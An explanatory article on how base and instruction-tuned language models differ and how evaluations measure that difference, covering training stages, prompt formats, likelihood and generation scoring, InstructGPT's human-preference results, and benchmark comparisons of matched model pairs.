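# Measured Capability Differences Between Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models

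## What base and instruction-tuned models are, and how they are scored

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A base model is the network after its first and longest stage of training, on web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. An instruction-tuned model, or tuned model for short, is the same network after further training on requests and suitable replies. Chat assistants run on tuned models. Researchers compare the two to find out what the further training adds, and their results depend a good deal on how they word the questions and score the replies.

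### Next-token training

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network goes through a text one token at a time. At each position, it receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total penalty. To generate text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats until the model produces an end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit.

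The penalty has no term for truth or usefulness. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, contrasted the aim of predicting the next token on a web page with the aim to "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly named George W. Bush, but the base model, Llama 3.1 405B, went on to write about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009, while Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built on Llama 3.1, gave the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

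### From base model to tuned model

The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues' tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. It starts with supervised fine-tuning. Hired labellers wrote example replies to prompts, and the developers continued next-token training on about 13,000 prompts paired with these replies. In current practice, developers compute the training loss only on the reply's tokens, so that the model learns to produce replies rather than predict what users type.

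The developers then fitted a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt *x* and a reply *y* and returns a single number *r*(*x*, *y*). Labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. For each pair, with preferred reply *y_w* and rejected reply *y_l*, the loss is

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y_w*) − *r*(*x*, *y_l*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

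The σ term is the predicted chance that a labeller prefers *y_w*. Equal scores predict 50%, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. PPO maximises *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_SFT(*y*|*x*)), where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for reply *y* to prompt *x*, π is the model in training, and π_SFT is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The second term penalises the model for drifting away from π_SFT. Without this penalty, training would do more to reinforce replies that the reward model overrates, since its scores only approximate human preferences.

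Two later methods use a different training signal. Direct preference optimization trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which produces an RL-trained model, takes its reward from a program that compares a final answer with a key or runs code against tests. Developers often use several methods in a row, so a model described as "tuned" has usually been through more than one. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 was trained on about a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 checkable prompts.

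### One question, three prompts

ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science, includes this question: Anna ran 100 metres in 20 seconds, so what was her average speed? The options are (A) 2 m/s, (B) 5 m/s, (C) 20 m/s and (D) 25 m/s.

The simplest way to put this to a model is as plain text to complete: the word "Question:", the question itself, and then "Answer:". This is called a zero-shot prompt because it includes no worked examples. A base model may well write "5 m/s", but it may then add another physics question, because quizzes on the web come in lists. Without the word "Answer:", a reply is even less likely. Lambert gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) note in *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* that textbooks print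 wrong answers on purpose to explain the mistake, so a base model can continue "Answer:" with "C" and then explain why C is wrong. That is a good prediction of how a textbook would continue, but a marking program would count it as an error.

A few-shot prompt puts some solved questions of the same kind above the new one. The examples show the model what the task is and what an answer looks like, such as a single letter followed by a line break. A base model will probably copy the pattern, write "B", and then make up another question, which the evaluator's program cuts off. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, tested 26 base models of two billion parameters at successive points in their training. They judged each way of testing by whether its scores rose as training went on, were clearly above chance, and ranked the models consistently.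 By these criteria, prompts with five examples beat prompts with none in 70% of the comparisons.

A chat template puts the question in the format used during the tuned model's fine-tuning. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a label assigns it to the system (standing instructions), the user or the assistant. The prompt ends after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and a tuned model then writes its answer and the marker that closes the turn. These markers were rare or absent in the training data of many base models. Lambert describes a training exercise in which a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model rambled, repeated the prompt and produced malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, the model gave short answers to the same prompts and then stopped.

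Differences in when models stop generating greatly affect the length of their outputs. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the OLMo-3-7B base model's outputs averaged 433 tokens, while those of the tuned model made from it averaged 31 on the same prompts.

Templates can also add text to a request. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) shows the same request in the Qwen, Mistral and Llama 3 formats, and only the Qwen version starts with a system message about being a helpful assistant.

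### Three ways of scoring

Likelihood scoring involves no writing at all. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the procedure as their widely used evaluation software runs it. The program appends each candidate answer *a* to the prompt *x*, reads off the probability the model gives to each token of the answer, and adds the logarithms:

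log P(*a*|*x*) = Σ log *p*(*a_j* | *x*, *a_1*, …, *a_(j−1)*).

The model's choice is the candidate with the highest total. This suits base models because their tendency to ramble doesn't affect the score.

Summing log-probabilities also favors short answers. Suppose one answer has two tokens with probability 0.5 each and another has four tokens with probability 0.6 each. The totals are −1.39 and −2.04, so the short answer scores higher even though the model gave each token of the longer one a higher probability. Evaluators therefore often divide the total by the answer's length. Some subtract the answer's log-probability without the question, so that an answer doesn't score higher just because its wording is common.

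Scores also depend on how the answer options are presented. In a cloze prompt, the model gets only the question, and the program scores the full text of each answer. In a lettered prompt, the model also sees the options, and the program scores their letters, so the result depends partly on the model's skill at matching an answer to its label. Biderman and colleagues tested several base models on ARC-Challenge in both formats, with no examples in the prompt. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with cloze prompts and 72.4% with lettered ones, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, which is about chance.

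Changing what is scored can remove most of the measured effect of tuning. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, turned the options of about 89,000 questions into plain statements and checked which statement in each set a model assigned the highest probability. Across 95 models, base and tuned models of a given size did about equally well. When the same models answered the questions in writing, accuracy rose steeply with size, and tuned models' written accuracy exceeded their statement accuracy at smaller sizes than base models' did. Ordinary likelihood scoring, which includes the question and options in the prompt, followed the same pattern as the written answers. The authors infer that tuning mainly improves how well a model turns a weak preference into a definite choice. The data fit that interpretation, but another model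 wrote the statements, and their wording could still affect the probabilities.

For tuned models, evaluators more often let the model write an answer and then run an extractor over the text. With closed models they often have no alternative, because many commercial services do not release the probabilities. A generated answer earns credit only if it is correct, finishes before the length limit and appears where the extractor looks. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) illustrates the last condition with the question about Anna. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." An RL-trained model made from it put the letter B inside the box command that mathematicians use to frame a result. An extractor that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong and the RL-trained model right. Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the measured gain from reinforcement learning is 30.6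 points with that extractor, but 9.8 points on the same outputs with one that accepts either form.

Many requests have no answer key, so evaluators ask people which of two outputs they prefer. They usually report a win rate, the share of prompts on which labellers prefer a model's output to that of a fixed baseline. This was the main measure used to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3. Win rates reflect things that automatic scorers miss, such as whether a summary kept to the requested length. They also reflect tone, layout and length, so a correct "5 m/s" followed by an invented quiz would probably lose to the correct answer alone. Labellers' preferences also differ, and those who judged InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The measure is also somewhat circular, because the reward model learned from the same people's judgments. To check for this, Ouyang and colleagues hired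 a separate group of labellers who had produced no training data.

### Many attempts at one problem

A model that samples its tokens gives different answers on different tries, so one attempt can undersell it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The usual estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who were testing OpenAI's programming model Codex. They drew *n* samples for each problem, counted the *c* correct ones and computed

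pass@k = 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct sample. The final score averages the result over all problems.

If a model solves a problem in 2 of 10 samples, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 gives 0.67 and underestimates pass@5 on average. Chen and colleagues took 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@*k* for *k* up to 100.

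The best Codex model without extra fine-tuning solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. A user can reach the second figure only with a way to pick out the correct sample, such as a set of tests. A higher temperature, which makes sampling more random, lowers the score with one sample but raises it with a hundred, because the samples differ more. Pass@k is a poor fit for multiple choice because blind guessing among four options gets at least one correct answer in ten tries about 94% of the time.

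### Ability, default behaviour and matched pairs

A model's default behaviour is how it responds to an ordinary request, while its ability is what it can do under some prompt, perhaps one that took hours to find. The two can differ greatly in a base model. Ouyang and colleagues observed that GPT-3 could summarise and answer questions about code but "requires more careful prompting" than InstructGPT.

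The experiments of Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, put numbers on the gap. They ran the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks and changed only the prompt:

| Prompt | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Bare question | 38.2 |
| Qwen's chat template | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 23.8 |
| Template from DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 0.0 |

The weights were the same in every row, so the zero does not show that the model lacks the mathematical ability. The R1-Zero template made Llama and DeepSeek base models more likely to answer a question at all, so it is not simply a bad template. A high score shows that a model has an ability, provided guessing and leaked test questions cannot explain the result, but a low score shows only that the ability did not appear with one particular prompt and scorer.

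Chan and colleagues go further and argue that a base model's output cannot be taken as an attempt at a correct answer, because pretraining rewards likely text and the model may reach a valid conclusion only by copying a pattern. Their objection is strongest against studies that treat a base model's errors as limits on its reasoning. It is weaker against high scores over many varied questions, though researchers still need to check that no simple pattern in the wording reveals the answer.

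A model's score therefore depends on the prompt and the scorer, and so does its rank among other models. When Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian base models under two reasonable setups, both with five examples, the two rankings were largely reversed. Published scores for base and tuned models are especially hard to compare because, as Lambert notes, likelihood scoring is more common after pretraining, while scoring generated answers is the norm after tuning.

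Two models from different developers differ in size, data and length of pretraining, any of which could account for a gap between them. Researchers therefore use matched pairs, each consisting of a base model and the tuned or RL-trained model made from it. The gap within a pair reflects the combined effect of all the training between the two models. For OLMo-3-7B, that training was supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so comparing the base and final models cannot show how much each stage contributed. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, Lyu rejected twelve candidate pairs and kept only those with no fine-tuning on demonstrations or another model's outputs between the base model and the RL-trained one.

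Even when a base model is compared with its own tuned version, no prompt format is neutral. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave base and tuned models identical text, which controls the wording but may put the tuned models at a disadvantage, so a follow-up tested 21 tuned models in their own formats. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) ran each base model and its tuned partner both with plain text and with the chat template. That design can separate the effect of training from the effect of format, but it requires twice as many runs.

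The base model in a pair may also not be a pure text predictor. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) notes that Qwen3-8B-Base ships with the chat template of its instruction-tuned counterpart. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models answered every bare question instead of continuing it. They suspect that the pretraining data included questions joined to their answers. If they are right, comparing the two models in such a pair understates the effect of instruction data, because the base model has already been trained on some.

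## Human preference: InstructGPT against GPT-3

In a study published early in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked paid labellers to choose between the outputs of GPT-3 and those of InstructGPT, its tuned version. The labellers chose InstructGPT by a wide margin. They also preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The evidence that tuning made the small model more capable than the large one is much weaker than the evidence that labellers preferred it.

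### Models, prompts and labellers

OpenAI tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters, so each tuned model can be compared with a base model of the same size. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the example replies, ranked outputs for the reward model and did the main evaluations. The three training stages used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts. The contractors wrote nearly 90% of the first set, because few people were sending instructions to GPT-3 at the time. OpenAI's API customers wrote 80% of the second set and all of the third. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI also kept training InstructGPT on some of GPT-3's original text, which limited how far its scores fell on public benchmarks.

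The test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. In the reward-model data, 46% of customer prompts were requests for a piece of text, 12% were open questions and 11% were requests for ideas. The labellers had not written these prompts, so they had to guess what the customers wanted. When producing training data, they put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluations OpenAI told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more.

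### Direct and indirect comparisons

Labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT's outputs to the 175B GPT-3's on 85 ± 3% of prompts, and on 71 ± 4% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt.

The claim about the 1.3B model relies instead on an indirect comparison. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often each model beat a common opponent, the 175B model after supervised fine-tuning alone, which they chose because it performed near the middle of the group. The 1.3B InstructGPT beat that opponent more often than the 175B GPT-3 did, whether or not GPT-3 was given the few-shot prompt. They give no head-to-head figure for these two models. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), nevertheless describes the result as a preference for the 1.3B model's outputs over GPT-3's.

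Comparing two models through their results against a common opponent can mislead, because a model might do well against one opponent for reasons that don't apply to another. Such results are usually linked with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each competitor a strength *s* and gives the probability that A beats B as σ(*s_A* − *s_B*), the same form as in the reward model's loss. The odds of A beating B are then A's odds against the common opponent divided by B's.

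Two other comparisons in the study have both direct and indirect figures, so they can be used to check the indirect method. OpenAI also tuned 175B GPT-3 models on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. InstructGPT beat the common opponent 73.4% of the time, the FLAN version 29.8% and the T0 version 26.8%. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN version 87% of the time and the T0 version 88%. In direct comparisons, it beat them 78 ± 4% and 79 ± 4% of the time. The indirect method predicted the right winner both times but overstated its win rate by about nine points. The 1.3B model would therefore probably beat the 175B GPT-3 in a direct comparison, but the size of its lead is unknown.

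### Was the contest fair to GPT-3?

A base model often fails to treat a request as a request, so GPT-3 might have lost only because it lacked a good prompt. To find one, two of the paper's researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 and came up with two prefixes to put before the user's instruction. They chose the prefix that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. It cut InstructGPT's odds of winning from nearly 6 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. InstructGPT still won clearly, so the lack of a general instruction-following prompt cannot explain the whole result. But the test used one prefix for every kind of task, while a customer who wanted, say, product descriptions would normally have included examples of them in the prompt. The test therefore doesn't show how well GPT-3 would have done with a good prompt for each task.

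The test prompts were a second possible source of unfairness, because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of these set up a text to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names or a few labelled tweets followed by an unlabelled one. The results did not change significantly, although InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes. This makes it unlikely that InstructGPT won just because the prompts were written for it. It also partly answers the objection about task-specific prompts, since these customers had written theirs for GPT-3. However, they may have put little effort into some of the prompts, which were as bare as "Name some rare gems".

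The third concern was that InstructGPT might have learned the tastes of 40 particular labellers. The separate group hired to check for this, who had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the training labellers. Ouyang and colleagues also split their training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. InstructGPT had evidently learned something more general than the quirks of individuals. Still, the new labellers came from the same two contracting firms, and these checks would not detect a bias that most people share, such as a liking for confident prose.

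### Instructions, constraints and facts

Labellers also answered yes-or-no questions about each output, and good style is less likely to influence these answers than an overall preference. InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to attempt the instructed task and to follow explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit. When the output should contain only information from the input, as in summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures combine the three model sizes because there were too few outputs to compare each size reliably.

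One of the labellers' prompts, which gave a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list, shows what could lie behind such scores. GPT-3 wrote only the recipe's next step, baking at 350° for 20 to 25 minutes. InstructGPT wrote the same step and then listed the ingredients, including a pound of ground beef and eight zucchini, though it invented both amounts. Most people would still find InstructGPT's reply more useful.

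TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception, gives a more independent measure of accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues used both human judges and specially trained grading models. The share of answers that the grading models marked as both true and informative depended heavily on the prompt:

| Prompt | GPT-3 175B (%) | InstructGPT 175B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six example questions with answers | 25.1 | 68.9 |
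| Instruction to research carefully and decline if unsure | 22.6 | 49.4 |
| Both together | 24.2 | 31.5 |

InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 with every prompt, by 7 to 44 points. The instruction was to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and such a reply counts as true but not informative. On truth alone, InstructGPT scored 61.0% and GPT-3 scored 43.8% with both parts of the prompt.

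The clear gains in truthfulness came at the larger sizes. The study found that the 1.3B InstructGPT model, the one in its most striking preference result, was slightly worse on TruthfulQA than GPT-3 of the same size. With the six example questions, the grading models marked 29.7% of the tuned model's answers as true, against 31.2% for the base model, although they marked more of its answers as both true and informative (28.5% against 19.3%).

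### What labellers were asked to compare

The comparisons with the FLAN and T0 models show how much a preference result depends on the requests. Each of those models was trained on about a million examples, against 13,000 prompts in InstructGPT's supervised stage. Labellers rated them above plain GPT-3, but only about level with GPT-3 given the winning prefix. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the contents of the training collections. Public language tasks are mostly ones that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The order might well have been different on a test set of classification questions, so the results here measure preference on the work that OpenAI's customers sent in 2021.

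### From preferred to more capable

The same study contains a direct test of whether the small tuned model was more capable than the large base model. Ouyang and colleagues ran their models on public benchmarks with worked examples in the prompt, which suits a base model:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 175B | InstructGPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 55.9 |
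| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 23.9 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 27.7 |

F1 and BLEU measure overlap with reference answers, and higher scores are better. The small model was far behind on common-sense prediction, reading and translation, but labellers still preferred its replies to customers' requests.

*Instruction Induction* (2022) also found an advantage for InstructGPT, on a task closer to following instructions. Researchers showed models a few input-output pairs and asked them to write the instruction that connected them. The largest InstructGPT model reached at least 75% of human performance on 13 of 24 tasks, while the largest GPT-3 was far below human performance throughout. Among the smaller models, the tuned versions had no significant advantage over base models of the same size. Labellers' votes had not measured this task, and the tuned models'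 advantage in those votes carried over to it only at the largest size.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) makes the most thorough case against inferring a model's capability from human preference votes. The researchers tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using people's conversations with it. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the tuned models' replies to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

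On benchmarks of knowledge, programming and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13B base model scored 20, its imitation version 15 and ChatGPT 31. Imitation training instead changed the style of the replies. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, and the model with the most imitation data 81%. The share of outputs in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, an imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

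Some of the drop on Natural Questions may come from the scoring, which requires an exact match with a short answer. A model trained on long conversations may give the right answer inside a longer sentence. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between conversational training and the benchmarks. Training on 6,000 short factual questions and answers raised the 13B model's score to 27, though part of that gain could also come from learning the format. But crowdworkers rated the imitation models close to ChatGPT while the benchmarks showed a wide gap, and format alone seems unlikely to explain that difference.

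The evidence for InstructGPT is stronger than the evidence for the imitation models. Its labellers had training and written guidance, and they were told to weigh truth heavily in the final evaluations. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3, whereas the imitation models sounded more confident but were no more accurate. Still, the imitation study shows that people who lack the time or expertise to check an answer can rate it highly for its form, and this also applies to InstructGPT. Preference votes alone therefore cannot show that a tuned model contains more knowledge than its base model.

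### Length and style in preference votes

More recent work has tried to measure how much a text's form affects people's preferences. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that a model had written at three levels of quality. The better document was almost always longer. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again after the researchers had replaced the weaker document in each pair with a new one, longer than the better document. The better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

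If length helps a document as much as it hurts its rival, about two thirds of the original advantage over an even split was associated with length. That share is roughly an upper bound on bias toward length itself, since a longer memo may cover more of the law and the rewritten documents may have improved in other ways. Still, even experienced professionals working in their own field also favoured length, or something associated with it.

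Larger datasets from public voting sites show the same pattern. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare two anonymous models. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for the difference in style between the two answers. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than the other had 19% higher odds of winning, controlling for other formatting and for which models were competing. Controlling for length and language as well reduced the figure to 11%. Varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

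These are associations, and good models may simply format their answers well. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that the adjusted ranking was a better guide to capability. Across 38 models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark results, correlated at 0.72 with the raw ranking and 0.64 with the fully adjusted one. The site's own team takes a similar view in *compar:IA* (2026). It warns that longer, more confident answers may win votes without giving better information, but does not regard the data as invalid.

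Style matters twice for a model like InstructGPT, because human preferences are used to train its reward model as well as to evaluate its answers. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of reward models trained on very large amounts of preference data, identified length as the main style factor, though length had less influence on some tests as training grew. Attempts to remove the length bias can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes an older reward model that favoured correct answers mainly when they were wordy. Newer models trained to avoid this sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a correct one. Using AI judges instead of people does not solve the problem either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical answer twice as long as another gained an average of 1.3 places in AI judges' rankings.

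Ouyang and colleagues give no win rates adjusted for length, so it is unclear how much length contributed to InstructGPT's wins. There are reasons to doubt that it was the main cause. The labellers' guidelines listed overlong and rambling answers as a fault, and the example replies to the labellers' own prompts averaged only 38 tokens. Base models also tend to run on, so a preference for longer answers could even have helped GPT-3. Tone is harder to rule out. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it learned to hedge because they had told labellers to reward humility. If so, preference training taught the model a manner of speaking that made its answers less plain.

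### Following a request as an ability

One view is that doing what a request asks is itself an ability, and that a preference vote measures it roughly as users experience it. Someone who asks for a shopping list and gets a baking temperature has no use for whatever else the model knows about food. Gudibande and colleagues concede this point, reporting that their base models often failed to follow instructions while the imitation models stayed on task. Votes can also capture quality that a checklist misses. In the experiment with lawyers, direct comparisons identified the better document 67% of the time, compared with 54% for scores against an expert checklist, although the follow-up showed that some of this advantage was associated with length.

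Some evidence for this ability doesn't depend on human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues gave both 175B models sentence openings to complete and measured the toxicity of the results with an automatic classifier. With no instruction, the two scored almost the same, 0.231 for GPT-3 and 0.234 for InstructGPT. GPT-3 scored 0.233 when asked for respectful completions and 0.285 when asked for offensive ones, while InstructGPT scored 0.196 and 0.400. The change in instruction had about four times as much effect on the tuned model. InstructGPT followed requests for offensive text as readily as requests for respectful text, so the ability doesn't imply good behaviour, but it is real, and length doesn't obviously explain it.

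OpenAI suggested that tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but which were hard to bring out with prompts, since tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. That small share makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because a model can learn new behavior from little data. One example in the study fits the explanation well. GPT-3 was given a short program and asked about the purpose of one of its variables. In the sample that Ouyang and colleagues printed, it replied with four multiple-choice options, but over repeated attempts it answered the question about half the time. InstructGPT answered such questions reliably, though its printed answer to this one was not quite correct.

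## Benchmark scores of matched pairs

Tone and layout affect scores on a benchmark with an answer key less than they affect human votes, so such a benchmark is a better test of whether tuning makes a model more capable. Tuned models score well above their base models on tests of following instructions. On exams and school mathematics, tuned and base models score about the same on average when the prompt includes worked examples. The largest reported gaps, in either direction, come from studies that used different prompts or sampling methods for the two models.

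### Kinds of task left out of training

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google ran an early large test in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They tuned LaMDA-PT, a 137B base model, on the FLAN task collection, which was built from 62 datasets with ten templates for each, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. The tuned model is also called FLAN.

To test whether tuning also helped with tasks the model hadn't been trained on, the researchers sorted the datasets into twelve types and left out a whole type at a time. The model they tested on entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another) was tuned without entailment data, and also without paraphrase data because the two tasks are so similar.

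With no examples in the prompt, FLAN outscored the 175B GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It also outscored GPT-3 on ten datasets when only GPT-3 was given examples. For both counts, FLAN used the prompt template that had scored best on separate development questions, where these existed. GPT-3 is not FLAN's base model, but Wei and colleagues also compared FLAN with LaMDA-PT, which is, and found significant gains on most datasets. The two models received different prompts, however. LaMDA-PT was unsuited to plain instructions, so the researchers gave it the prompts written for GPT-3, while FLAN's classification prompts ended with a list of the allowed answers. Some of the gap may therefore come from the prompts.

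When Wei and colleagues tuned the model without instructions, using only inputs and outputs or adding just the dataset's name to each input, it did much worse on task types left out of training. Average scores rose as they added more task types to the training data, and had not levelled off at seven. Worked examples in the prompt raised FLAN's scores further, especially on translation and other tasks with long or varied answers. Wei and colleagues suggest that the examples made the expected format clearer, which would mean that some of FLAN's zero-shot mistakes were formatting mistakes.

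FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun resolution. In these tests, a model finishes a sentence or paragraph, which pretraining already teaches it to do, so an instruction adds little. If tuning had improved the model's common sense in general, its scores should have risen here too.

The effect of tuning also depended on model size. Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 422M, 2B, 8B, 68B and 137B parameters. Tuning raised scores on new task types for the two largest and lowered them for the other three. The researchers tentatively suggest that learning about 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general. They did not test this explanation, and the model size at which tuning starts to help could differ with other training data.

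### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives exam scores for the GPT-4 base model and for the same model after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Across the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections, the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%.

The prompt suited a base model because it imitated a printed answer key, with solved problems and explanations followed by the new problem. The model wrote an explanation and then chose a letter. OpenAI left out the free-response sections because its way of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The result therefore provides little evidence about the open-ended writing that made up most of InstructGPT's test prompts.

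Individual exams moved much more than the average:

| Exam (multiple choice) | Base (%) | Tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3 | 71.7 |
| AMC 12, a mathematics contest | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5 | 67.5 |
| SAT Writing | 90.9 | 84.1 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7 | 57.8 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0 | 76.7 |

The tuned model did better on 13 of the 28 exams and the base model on 15, and their scores differed by an average of 5.5 points in either direction. The individual changes don't show that tuning helped with chemistry or hurt economics. Those two exams have 60 multiple-choice questions each, so both changes amount to eight questions, and the AMC 12 gain is three questions out of 25. A score of about 75% on a 60-question exam has a standard error of nearly six points. The changes also follow no clear pattern by subject, since the mathematics score rose on the GRE and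 fell on the SAT. The average score across the exams is more reliable, and it suggests that tuning had little effect on GPT-4's performance on these exams with this kind of prompt.

### Eighty-one pairs and a hundred skills

GPT-4 is a single pair. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 81 pairs, using existing results for 3,811 models on 9,523 questions from five benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), BBH (varied reasoning problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning over long stories) and IFEval. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. In one item, the model must write a social media post about the hajj, all in lowercase, with the word "story" at least twice.

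To break the scores down by skill, Arda and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini list the skills each question requires. This gave 13,276 different descriptions, which they grouped by meaning into 100 skills. One skill, centred on the quadratic formula, covers 451 questions, and another, on word-count limits, covers 418.

They then estimated each model's mastery of each skill on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method predicts the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

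σ(*f*(α(θ − *d*) ⊙ *q*)).

Here θ lists the model's mastery of the 100 skills, and *d* lists the question's difficulty on each. The list *q* has a 1 for every skill the question needs and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so unneeded skills have no effect. The number α reflects how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function *f* is a small neural network, built so that higher mastery can never lower the predicted chance of success. Fitting the formula to the recorded answers gives the mastery estimates.

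Averaged over the 81 pairs, the tuned models' mastery was more than 0.01 higher on 38 of the 100 skills and more than 0.01 lower on 36. Only 14 differences were statistically significant after correcting for the number of skills tested. Eleven of these were gains, mostly in following instructions, and three were losses of at most 0.06. Mastery of skills drawn mainly from IFEval rose in every model family, by 0.126 on average, while mastery of those drawn mainly from MuSR fell in every family. In mathematics and science, mastery barely changed or fell slightly in most families.

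The other 86 skills may also have changed without reaching significance, because the correction sets a strict threshold (*p* below 0.0005) and 36% of the skills have fewer than ten questions. The skill labels also warrant some caution. Three human annotators accepted 84% of a sample of the matches between skills and questions, but the mastery estimates added almost no information to a model's accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 subtasks. The main finding is therefore close to what ordinary scores would show, which is a clear rise on IFEval and small, mixed changes elsewhere.

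Arda and colleagues warn that their comparison is observational and does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Pairs from one family also tend to share data and training methods, so the 81 pairs provide less evidence than 81 independent pairs would.

### One task each for Qwen3

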